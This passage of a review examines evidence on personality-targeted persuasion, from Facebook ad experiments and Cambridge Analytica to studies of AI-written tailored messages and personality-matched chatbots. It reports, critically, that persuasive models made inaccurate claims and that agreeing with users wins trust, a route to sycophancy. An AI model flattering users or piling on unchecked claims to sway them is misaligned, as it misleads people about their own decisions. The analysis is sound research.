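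Some details of the data favor the critics. In the beauty experiment, matching had no effect on clicks. If all the buyers arrived by clicking, 4.6% of those who clicked on a matched advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. The matched advertisements might have made people more willing to buy after clicking, but it is at least as plausible that they drew clicks from different people. In the crossword experiment, the audience low in openness produced nearly all of the effect and also had the most uneven delivery, with the matched advertisement reaching 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. Unequal group sizes don't by themselves bias a comparison of rates, but these people clearly weren't assigned at random with equal odds.

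The beauty effect is also suspiciously large for the difference in personality that supposedly caused it. People with the Likes used to target the extraverted audience averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in extraversion, and those with the Likes used to target the introverted audience averaged only 0.20 below it. The quiet advertisement sold twice as well as the lively one among the introverts and about a fifth worse among the extraverts, so the advertisements' relative sales differed 2.5-fold between audiences 0.74 standard deviations apart. If extraversion alone caused that difference, and if the effect grows steadily with the trait, a gap of one full standard deviation would produce a 3.4-fold difference, which few findings in personality research come close to. Fans of *Stargate* and fans of Slightly Stoopid probably differ in other ways that affect how they shop, and with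 only 62 to 121 purchases in each group, chance may have contributed too.

Matz and colleagues had only one Like per person to work from, so they consider their results a conservative estimate of what better profiles could do. That follows if personality caused the difference in sales, which is disputed.

They also describe a privacy risk that doesn't depend on whether matching ads to personality works. A company can show a link only to people with a Like that indicates introversion. Anyone who follows the link then unknowingly reveals something about her personality, without the company needing to see her profile.

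### What Cambridge Analytica took

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's before the 2016 US election. It wanted personality scores for voters. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, built an app to provide them. The app relied on the same idea as myPersonality but had no connection to it.

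The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ruled in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception. The firm was bankrupt by then and didn't contest the case. According to the commission, Kogan's app paid people to take a personality survey and requested access to their Facebook accounts. It displayed a promise not to download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which link to their profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans took part.

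At that time, Facebook also let apps collect information about a user's friends. Through the survey-takers, Kogan obtained data on another 50 to 65 million people, at least 30 million of them identifiable Americans. Facebook's estimate was higher, at up to 87 million people worldwide. Kogan fitted a model to the survey-takers' answers and Likes, used it to score their friends, and matched the scores to voter records. This was not what the survey-takers had consented to, and Facebook's default settings were the only basis for any consent from their friends.

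The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized Cambridge Analytica's computers in 2018 and reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data was used to train them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff doubted them. The regulator also found that the firm had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries.

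Neither regulator tried to measure whether the personality scores changed any votes, and neither showed that they did. To find out, the campaign would have had to withhold the targeted messages from a random group of voters, then compare their turnout or support with that of voters who received them. In 2017, Matz and colleagues mentioned press reports that one of the campaigns had used psychological profiles to keep people away from the polls, but said it was uncertain whether the reports were true.

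Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes out of about 4.8 million. If personality matching won votes at the same rate as it sold cosmetics, about five per 100,000 people reached, then reaching every voter in Michigan would have gained roughly 250 votes. The rate could be quite different for politics, and possibly lower, because most voters already have a party, while few people have strong views about cosmetics. In online experiments, personality-matched political messages have sometimes changed how people say they will vote, but stated intentions are easier to change than actual votes.

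In *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting*, Repp drew on expert interviews, social media posts and spending data from Germany's 2025 federal election. Repp found that parties still targeted voters but, under European privacy and advertising rules, had largely abandoned direct psychographic profiling, which sorts voters by psychological traits. The Cambridge Analytica affair is good evidence that a company can take personality data on a vast scale without meaningful consent, but it does little to show that the data won anyone an election.

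### The harm in a mismatched message

Most of the experiments so far compare a matched message with a mismatched one, which can overstate what an advertiser would gain by switching from a generic message to a matched one. Suppose three advertisements reach equal numbers of people, and 100 people buy after the generic one, 105 after the matched one and 70 after the mismatched one. The matched advertisement produces 50% more buyers than the mismatched one, but only 5% more than the generic one.

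The beauty and crossword experiments had no generic advertisement, so it is unclear how much of their effect came from matched ads appealing to people and how much from mismatched ads putting them off. The puzzle-game experiment did compare a gentler text with the company's standard one. But the standard text, which opened with "FIRE!" and promised "intense action", wasn't neutral for an introverted audience, and the gentler text may simply have been better written. Matz and colleagues report some evidence that better writing wasn't the whole explanation.

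Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*, tried to separate the benefit of matching a message to its audience from the harm of mismatching it. In an experiment with 689 American adults, messages promoting volunteer work did substantially worse when they contained more elements that conflicted with people's reasons for volunteering. In another experiment, with 1,101 adults, liberals and conservatives saw appeals to liberal or conservative values, and the harm from a mismatched appeal was greater than the benefit from a matched one. The researchers conclude that a generic message may sometimes be the better choice.

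*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of the field, pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. It found that matching a message to people's motivations (their goals, needs and values) increased persuasion by an average of r = .20. For example, people who volunteer to meet others respond better to a message about networking, while people who volunteer out of altruism respond better to one about the good of society. In the training course example from the first section, an r of .20 means 60 sign-ups per hundred readers instead of 40. Other kinds of message matching usually average less than .10.

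The .20 is an average over very different experiments, some of which found no effect or found that matching backfired. Effects were larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivations and when the matched message fit a person's situation instead of a lasting characteristic. They were also larger when the experimenters had induced the motivation themselves, for instance by having participants think about their ambitions before reading the message. None of these conditions applies to the accountant. Her neuroticism is a lasting characteristic that someone has to measure, and without tailoring she would get an ordinary answer, not one designed to clash with her personality.

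Palm and Tims (2025), in *The influence of personality traits on the effect of persuasion strategies*, are more optimistic. They reviewed 80 articles on the Big Five and persuasion and found that strategies matched to personality clearly outperformed "non-matching" ones, while "contra-matching" ones were often counterproductive. Their definitions weaken the first finding. Non-matching means that the message used no persuasion strategy at all, so the comparison mixes the effect of matching with the effect of trying to persuade people. Contra-matching means that the strategy was picked at random, as it would in effect be by a persuader with a worthless profile, so the second finding suggests that tailoring messages on bad data can backfire.

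Palm and Tims also found that people high in agreeableness respond most to persuasion strategies and people high in neuroticism respond least. In an article for practitioners, they add that the best way to persuade neurotic people is to appeal to consistency with what they have already decided. Someone who wanted to keep the accountant in her job might remind her that she promised her manager she would stay until spring. This might work on her, but it would probably work on many calm people too.

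### From a data trail to a changed decision

*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies to assess the whole process, from inferring personality to tailoring messages to changing behavior. It found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behavior. After controlling for flaws in design and evaluation, it found that the effect of the whole process approached zero.

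Five percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about .22, well below the .34 in the Facebook meta-analysis. Perla and colleagues attribute most of the variation in reported accuracy to how rigorous the studies were, and little of it to the type of model or data. A study can overstate its accuracy if researchers use the whole sample to choose which Likes to include and only then set some people aside for testing, because information about the test group has already leaked into the model. The British regulator remarked on a cruder version of this weakness in Cambridge Analytica's models, which did better on their own training data than they would have on strangers.

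Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, who found an r of .20, and Perla and colleagues, who found a near-zero result, mostly studied different questions. The first result concerns motivations that researchers measured or induced directly, and it includes changes in attitudes and intentions as well as behavior. The second concerns personality that a machine has to infer, and its finding on tailored messages is about behavior, which is harder to change than an opinion. Even if matching had an effect of .20 with perfect knowledge of the person, a profile this inaccurate would reduce it to about .04, as in the previous section's table, or 52 sign-ups per hundred readers instead of 48. Without mismatched messages as the comparison, there would be little effect left to detect.

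Tailoring answers to a poor profile can also be worse than not tailoring them at all. With a correlation of .22, an assistant that labels users "high" or "low" in a trait gives about 43% of them a mismatched answer. If a mismatch does a third more harm than a match does good, tailoring is no better on average than giving everyone the generic answer. With a good questionnaire's correlation of .9, a mismatch would have to do about six times as much harm as a match does good to cancel out the gains. The experiment on political values suggests that mismatches do more harm than matches do good, but values aren't traits, and nobody has measured the ratio for advice from an assistant.

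The evidence on advertising therefore gives little reason to fear a trait score by itself, at least one inferred from clicks. What people say about their own goals and circumstances is a greater concern, since matching ads to motivations and situations had larger effects than matching them to traits. Someone who wanted to steer the accountant would learn more from her first message to the assistant, where she says she has four months of savings left, than from any estimate of her neuroticism.

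## Persuasive messages written by AI to fit a reader's personality

The advertisers in the previous section needed people to write every version of a message, so they tested only a few. A language model can write a new version for each reader in seconds, at almost no cost. But tailoring adds to the model's persuasiveness only if the tailored messages persuade readers better than a single message the same model would have written for everybody.

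Headlines about "personalized AI persuasion" group together experiments that gave the model very different information, and a result from one kind of experiment is weak evidence about the others. An experiment on traits might tell the model that a reader, an accountant, is anxious. An experiment on demographics might tell it that she is 41, female and college-educated, and such experiments often include how she votes. An experiment on opinions might give it her own statement that she wants to quit her job because her manager ignores her.

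### Phone ads for extraverts and introverts

In 2024 Sandra Matz, who had led the Facebook advertising experiments, and colleagues including Jacob Teeny published seven experiments on AI-written messages. Most concerned personality traits, though some used moral values or political views. The total of 1,788 participants includes 297 people twice because they returned for the last experiment.

Researchers first asked GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone ads. In one pair, one ad was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Similar pairs covered openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The 120 readers rated which ad in a pair was more effective on an 11-point scale and filled in a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. Readers who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion favored the ad for extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations more. The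 equivalent figures were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness.

A repeat with 471 readers found weaker effects, from 0.16 for openness to 0.29 for extraversion. Agreeableness had no detectable effect either time. For sneakers, only openness and extraversion still made a difference, at 0.19 each. The researchers wrote no ads for neuroticism because they expected a message suited to calm people to appeal to anxious people as well. The best-known experiments in this field therefore did not test ads matched to the accountant's most prominent trait.

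These readers chose between two ads written for opposite kinds of people, so the results compare matched ads with mismatched ones. Only the last experiment compared a personalized ad with a generic one. The researchers picked each reader's most unusual score among openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and had ChatGPT write ads for someone with that trait. For example, a reader low in conscientiousness got a sneaker ad written for someone "disorganized and careless". For a weekend in Rome, readers rated the personalized ad 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 readers would favor it over the generic one. Readers also said they would spend $58 more on the trip. For the sneakers, neither difference was statistically significant.

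The seven experiments measured ratings and stated willingness to pay, not actual purchases, and matching a message to the reader's personality didn't always affect both. In an experiment where each of 320 readers saw only one version of each message, matched messages got higher ratings but had no detectable effect on how much people said they would pay or donate.

The profiles were also unusually accurate because they came from questionnaires. If traits were inferred as poorly as in the interview study described earlier, an effect of 0.29 would fall to about 0.06.

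Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested a single trait, openness, with political ads. They picked ten real ads from 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and a language model scored how strongly each ad's text would appeal to open people. Two groups, of 440 and 804 participants, rated the ads and answered a questionnaire on openness. Participants found an ad more persuasive when its score was closer to their own openness score, even after the analysis allowed for some ads being better and some participants being easier to please. The ratings measured how persuasive people found the ads, not whether the ads changed their views or votes. The AI only scored existing ads in this test, but two further studies showed that a model could also generate and check such ads in bulk.

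All of these studies used models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably write better tailored ads than GPT-3 did, but it would also write better generic ones, so better models won't necessarily make tailoring more valuable.

### When a style suits the topic

A message written for extraverts may do well with them for reasons unrelated to their personality. If the product is a music festival, for example, lively wording may work well on readers of any personality.

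In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) tested messages tailored to different personality traits on 618 mostly young, highly educated participants in China. An older version of GPT-4 wrote the messages. In the first study, readers compared messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches written for people high and low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching messages to readers' traits worked only for conscientiousness in the vaccine messages.

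The researchers noticed that the model had changed the content of the messages as well as the style. The smartwatch ad for people low in openness listed health data, calls and payments. The ad for people high in openness described the watch as "a timepiece of art" and gave few details about its functions. Someone high in openness might like that style and still want to know whether the watch could make payments.

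In the second study, Xu and colleagues told the model which features to mention in both versions, so the two differed mainly in style. Matching effects then appeared for nearly every combination, with Cohen's d mostly between 0.32 and 0.45. A third study tested other topics and traits, and 16 of 18 comparisons were significant. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests would be, because they come from six pairs of messages, each rated on three similar questions.

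The same studies found shared expectations about how people talk about a subject, which Xu and colleagues call topic stereotypes. On average, readers preferred agreeable wording for disaster donations, conscientious wording for vaccines, and extraverted wording for a music festival, regardless of their own personalities. For the festival, the average preference was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from neutral. Readers had no clear preference for bottled water, which the researchers had chosen as a topic not associated with any personality.

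A topic stereotype can make tailoring backfire even when trait matching works. Suppose readers prefer the lively festival ad by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and extraverts and introverts differ by 0.5, which is within the range Xu and colleagues found for matching. If preferences are normally distributed, about 83% of extraverts prefer the lively ad, but so do 67% of introverts. With equal numbers of each, sending everyone the ad written for their trait would give 58% of readers the ad they prefer. Sending everyone the lively ad would raise that to 75% and require no personality data.

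The early experiments are vulnerable to this problem to different degrees. Testing whether preference for the lively ad rises with extraversion avoids it, because an ad that suits everybody raises the average preference without changing the slope. The Rome experiment is more vulnerable because it compared each reader's personalized ad with a generic one, but never showed anyone an ad written for a different personality. An ad written for spontaneous travelers may be more persuasive than a generic one, even to people who plan carefully.

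### Other recent work on traits

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) examined AI-written messages personalized to the Big Five and found no detectable link between personalizing a message and people's ratings of it immediately afterward. However, people's ratings correlated with the share of personalized messages they had received on 14 of 17 measures. Small effects may build up over many messages, or some people may be more receptive to this kind of content than others, but the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

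*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to test neuroticism. In one study, 400 participants with the relevant trait chose between ads tailored to it by an AI and by human experts, and split almost evenly (51.1% to 48.9%). This shows that the AI could match human copywriters, but not that either ad worked better than an untailored one. In a second study, with 800 participants, AI ads built on general appeals such as authority and consensus beat human ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. Because the second study combined text with images, comparing the two results doesn't show whether general appeals work better than personality matching.

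In *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, all now old, to argue for positions on subjects such as the death penalty to a person with a stated trait. When that trait was neuroticism, the models used more words related to anxiety, although the paper credits only one model with really adapting its language to the trait. An assistant that did the same with the accountant could make her more worried than her situation warrants. The study shows a change in vocabulary, but no human readers took part, so it doesn't show whether anyone would find the messages persuasive.

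### Messages based on demographics

The largest early test of tailored AI messages was Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The study collected participants' demographics and politics, but no personality data, and gave this information to GPT-4, which wrote messages of about 200 words, each on a political issue. Some of the 8,587 participants got a message written for their own attributes, some got one written for the wrong attributes, and some got the model's best message for a general audience. The rest formed a control group.

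| Issue | Written for the reader | Written for the wrong attributes | Written for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The figures are percentage points of opinion change compared with the control group. Overall, the generic message did somewhat better than the tailored one, but the gap could easily be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic message was clearly better. Giving GPT-4 more attributes, up to nine, didn't detectably help.

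The NATO results are a real example of the problem with mismatched comparisons described in the previous section. The correctly targeted message was almost six times as persuasive as the wrongly targeted one, but less persuasive than the generic one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments on these issues may depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or stereotyped them. For example, a message that assumes a 41-year-old woman has children may irritate one who has none.

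Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also tailored messages to demographic and political characteristics. Their two US experiments, on immigration and school education, had 1,862 and 1,819 participants. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in a generic message, a tailored message or a short conversation. All of these approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except for one conversational approach that failed on immigration. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one.

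Argyle and colleagues calculated that they might have missed a difference smaller than about 1.5 points. They could therefore have missed a one-point benefit from tailoring, which would be between a quarter and two-fifths of the total effect. They can rule out the large gains that theories of persuasion predict, but not a modest gain.

The political studies measured opinions in surveys, where participants could change their answers without giving anything up. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behavior, though only through very small donations. Their American participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers had tailored some of the appeals to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals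 raised no more than generic ones, and appeals written for someone very different from the reader raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

In their second experiment, Caffier and colleagues reused the AI's appeals from the first but recruited new human writers, who this time wrote for people like themselves. Some of the improvement may be due to the new writers. Readers rated the AI's tailored and generic appeals almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Ratings and donations were only loosely correlated (.38). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), another study of AI persuasion, treats how persuasive people find a message and how far it moves them as separate outcomes.

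### GPT-4 with and without personal data in debates

The most quoted result in favor of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which Salvi and colleagues had people debate live against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic data about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation), but none received personality data.

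*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the main findings for the 900 participants as a 64.4% success rate for GPT-4 with personal data and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion compared with a human without that data. These figures express the same result, since odds 81.2% higher than even are 1.812 to 1, and 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 64.4%. The 64.4% is how often GPT-4 came out ahead of a human opponent, not the share of people whose minds it changed.

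The comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4 at the same time as it adds the data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Without the data, GPT-4 did not clearly beat human debaters. This suggests that the data helped, but one result can be clear and the other unclear even when the difference between the two conditions is small.

Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from very similar data, so the benefit in the debates needs explaining. In a debate, a model can try an argument, see the reply and adjust, so knowing someone's background may help it more than in a single message. The debate result could also be partly luck, since Hackenburg and Margetts had more than nine times as many participants.

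### Are demographics the wrong data?

In a letter to the journal, Teeny and Matz replied to Hackenburg and Margetts that the lack of an effect was to be expected, because the study had used "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarizes their reasoning that matching a message to people's demographics or opinions shouldn't make it more persuasive if people don't give these much psychological weight. An accountant who never thinks of herself as a woman in her forties has no particular reason to respond to a message written for one. Teeny and Matz would match messages to personality traits or moral values instead. They also thought that GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough.

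Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the criticism that their personalization was weak. Their readers barely noticed it, as those who received a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to say that it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. But Hackenburg and Margetts find the objection to using demographics "puzzling", since decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes. Campaigns also have this information about voters but rarely have their personality scores. The pair's experiment measured whether opinions changed, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited.

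Teeny and Matz are right that a failure with demographics doesn't show that traits would fail too. Demographics may predict someone's opinion on immigration without predicting which argument would change it. But the trait experiments they prefer mostly measured ratings, often in comparison with a mismatched message, and an advantage in ratings doesn't show that traits would have succeeded where demographics failed. Nobody in this dispute has randomly assigned people from the same population to generic, demographic and trait-based messages and measured the same change in opinion or behavior.

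The 2026 review *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* proposes classifying studies by the type of personal information they use, which would help make sense of their mixed results. Kellogg Insight's article about the review, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), reports that research commonly finds individualized messages do better than generic ones. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Hackenburg and Margetts or Argyle and colleagues. The article also reports that most studies have targeted only one trait, and that AI is for now more useful for choosing whom to show an ad than for personalizing its content.

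### What people already think, and why

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) partly tests the argument for richer data, because it personalized messages using people's reasons for their views, which bear much more directly on their decisions than their age does. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained why they held that view. The simplest form of personalization gave the model this rating and explanation. More elaborate forms also used nine demographic and political facts in training the model or choosing its replies. None used personality scores.

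Across all the methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The table compares personalization with the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Added opinion change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
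| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |

The reward model was a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. It worked well with open models that had received only basic training for conversation. With commercial models, it added little more than personal data did, so some of the results show a smaller difference between training and personalization than the headlines suggest. The two versions of GPT-4o differed far more in persuasiveness, which the researchers attribute to changes in how OpenAI trained the newer version after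 its initial training on text.

The 0.43 probably understates how much a model gains from knowing a person's opinions. Models without personal data still had conversations averaging seven turns, and people explain themselves when they argue. If the accountant writes that she can't bear another year with her manager, the assistant can respond to that even without a profile. The experiment therefore mostly measured the benefit of having such information before the conversation starts.

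Conversation made more difference than personal data. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Argyle and colleagues had found no advantage for conversation over written messages, but their conversations were shorter.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many checkable claims, but this made the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the false claims themselves persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But someone who reads 25 claims in nine minutes can't check most of them, regardless of personality.

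In other experiments from 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* explains that each respondent in both projects had one short written conversation with a model. Lin and colleagues found that the models relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, and little on sophisticated psychological techniques. This finding does not show whether matching a reader's traits would have worked better.

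The accountant's assistant could have all three kinds of information about her. In the political results, telling the model to argue with facts had more than five times the effect of adding people's own stated reasons. If those results carry over to career advice, a note about her neuroticism would need an effect that large to match the instruction to use facts.

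## Chatbots adapted to the user's personality

The experiments in the previous section changed a message to suit its reader. A developer can also change the assistant's character to suit the user, for instance by making it chatty with extraverts and reserved with introverts. The idea, called personality matching, comes from research on human relationships showing that people tend to like others who share their attitudes and traits, a tendency psychologists call similarity-attraction.

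An assistant matched to its user's personality might be better liked, more persuasive or more useful, but one of these doesn't guarantee the others. The accountant could enjoy talking to an assistant that sounds as worried as she is, and make a worse decision about her job because of it. In the five studies below that had human users, participants gave their opinions of the chatbot or its messages. Two of these studies also measured changes in opinions or decisions, and one recorded whether people finished a task. None measured how participants were doing after the experiment ended.

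### Shared opinions and shared personality

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested similarity in both personality and opinion on 1,000 British adults. Participants filled in the BFI-2's extraversion scale and answered four questions about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. They then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The system prompt instructed the model to be either extraverted or introverted, and to argue either for or against the proposal. In the published examples, the extraverted version writes short, excited sentences with many exclamation marks, while the introverted version is measured and cautious.

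The researchers assigned the assistant's personality and opinion at random, so it didn't adapt to users but resembled some of them by chance. Users then rated it on five-point scales. The table, calculated from the published regressions, shows how the ratings changed when the assistant resembled the user, for users whose own opinion or extraversion was one point from the middle of its scale.

| Rating | Assistant shares the user's opinion | Introvert gets the introverted assistant | Extravert gets the extraverted assistant |
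|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.43 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| Trust | +0.53 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Satisfaction | +0.36 | −0.41 | +0.05 |
| Persuasiveness | +0.52 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

A shared opinion raised trust by about half a standard deviation. It also made the assistant seem more competent, although the model was the same and its instructions were much the same. Averaged over all participants, a shared opinion had a standardized effect of 0.19 on perceived competence, 0.22 on trust and 0.16 on satisfaction. The effects of a shared personality were all slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.07.

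Introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. Both groups gave the extraverted assistant similar ratings. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a quiet partner, or that people have grown used to outgoing assistants. The prompt may also have changed traits other than extraversion. When GPT-5 answered a personality questionnaire under these instructions, the extraverted version also came out as more agreeable, more conscientious and calmer. Introverts may therefore have been reacting to an assistant that was less pleasant in several ways. The study tested no other trait, so it doesn't show how an anxious person would respond to an anxious assistant.

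Participants answered the opinion questions again after the conversation. On average, they had moved 0.20 points toward the assistant's position on the five-point scale with both the extraverted and introverted versions. Matching personalities made no detectable difference to the size of this shift.

Opinions moved further when the assistant disagreed with the user, even though people rated a disagreeing assistant as less persuasive. According to the regression, someone one point in favor of a proposal moved about 0.32 points toward a critical assistant and hardly at all toward a supportive one. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be especially good at persuading people who disagree with them. Random error in the answers to the four opinion questions could explain the result nearly as well. Because of this error, people who score far from the middle the first time tend to score closer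 to it the second time, even if nothing happens in between. If this effect moved everyone 15% of the way back to the middle and the assistant moved everyone 0.20 points in the direction it argued, the person in favor would move 0.35 points toward the critical assistant and 0.05 toward the supportive one. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody answered twice without a conversation in between.

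On either explanation, people were poor judges of how much an assistant had influenced them. The ratings are also higher when an assistant agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right, which is one way training on user approval can produce sycophancy. If the accountant says she has decided to quit, an assistant can earn her trust more easily by agreeing, which requires no profile, than by matching her personality.

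### A moderate personality for everyone

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) compared assistants on all five traits at once. In the study, 150 American adults had ten minutes to plan a one-day trip to New York with GPT-4o. A third used an assistant set low on every trait, a third used one set to medium and a third used one set high. Emotional stability replaced neuroticism as one of the traits, so the low version was meant to seem anxious as well as unimaginative, disorganized, quiet and cold.

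People liked the medium version best, giving it a median likeability rating of 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the high version and 4.0 for the low one. It scored higher than the low version on all six ratings, including trust and enjoyment, but clearly higher than the high version only on likeability and perceived intelligence.

Rahman and Desai also calculated how similar each user was to the assistant:

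similarity = 1 − d/√80

Here d is the straight-line distance between the user's five trait scores and the assistant's, and √80 is the largest distance possible on five-point scales. Similarity correlated with every rating, from .23 for how humanlike the assistant seemed to .30 for likeability. These correlations could reflect which version of the assistant people used rather than personality matching, because most people score in the middle or upper part of these scales. The average participant had a similarity of .80 to the medium assistant, .62 to the high one and .34 to the low one, so "well matched" participants had mostly talked to the medium assistant. Once the analysis accounted for which version each person used, most of the association faded, and only the result for trust was still statistically significant, barely (p = .049).

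This study also recorded whether people finished their task, which meant completing seven planning steps and getting an itinerary. With the low assistant, 44 of 50 people finished, compared with 41 with the medium one and 45 with the high one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that the best-liked assistant was the most useful. Finishing on time is a rough measure of usefulness, since nobody judged the itineraries or took the trip. A developer who only wants the assistant to be liked could give everyone the medium version and skip the questionnaire.

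### Explanations tailored to a job or hobby

*Personalized to Persuade* tested an assistant that tailored its explanations to people's jobs, fields of study and hobbies, but not to their personality traits. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to install automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to the assistant, which was based on GPT-5.4 and presented the experts' estimates as exaggerated.

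The assistant drew on the same prewritten arguments with all participants. It told half of them that it would explain things "based on your background in" their field, then used analogies from that field. Half of each group got a warm version, with praise and emojis, and the other half got a neutral one.

The neutral assistant that never mentioned the user's background reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either background references or warmth made the shift about 7 points smaller, but an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the one with neither. Both 7-point estimates are barely significant and smaller than the effects the study could reliably detect, so the exact ranking may not replicate. Still, the results don't support the idea that mentioning someone's job makes an argument more convincing.

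One possible reason is that the references diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words had nothing to do with the budget. Comparing flood barriers to provisions for bad debts gives the accountant more to read but no new reason to doubt the experts.

All the versions had a large effect on decisions, with no detectable difference between them. Of the participants who had approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who had rejected it then approved it. The scenario had no correct answer and participants had nothing to lose, so these switches measure influence, not whether people decided better or worse.

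The researchers also gave participants a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. None of the five traits predicted how much participants' confidence in the experts shifted, although agreeable people were somewhat less likely to reject the budget. A questionnaire this short could miss a weak relationship. The result is also only about who is easier to persuade, and leaves open whether explanations written for a person's traits would have worked better than ones written for their job.

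### Exercise messages

An assistant can clearly benefit people by encouraging them to exercise. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, 90 people who intended to be more active each described five situations from the past week. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote the message it would have sent, with and without the person's Big Five scores, or decided that no message was needed. The study tested four methods, ranging from a simple prompt to a model with extra training on people's feedback, and none of the others clearly beat the simple prompt.

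As the previous section mentioned, people's ratings were linked to their share of personalized messages but not to whether a given message was personalized. The researchers suggest that this reflects growing rapport, but that is hard to believe because the share varied so little between participants. They received 26 messages on average, and the standard deviation of the personalized share was only 3 percentage points, or less than one message. Even the full range, from 40% to 57%, amounts to about four messages, yet ratings were about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale at the top of that range than at the bottom.

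The researchers didn't assign these shares at random either. The shares depended on when the model chose to send a message, so people with higher shares may have described situations in which any message would have been welcome. The researchers checked for such differences in situations and found only weak ones, but they could compare only what they had recorded. Because every message was for a moment that had already passed, the study couldn't measure whether anyone exercised more.

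### Trait labels and visible behavior

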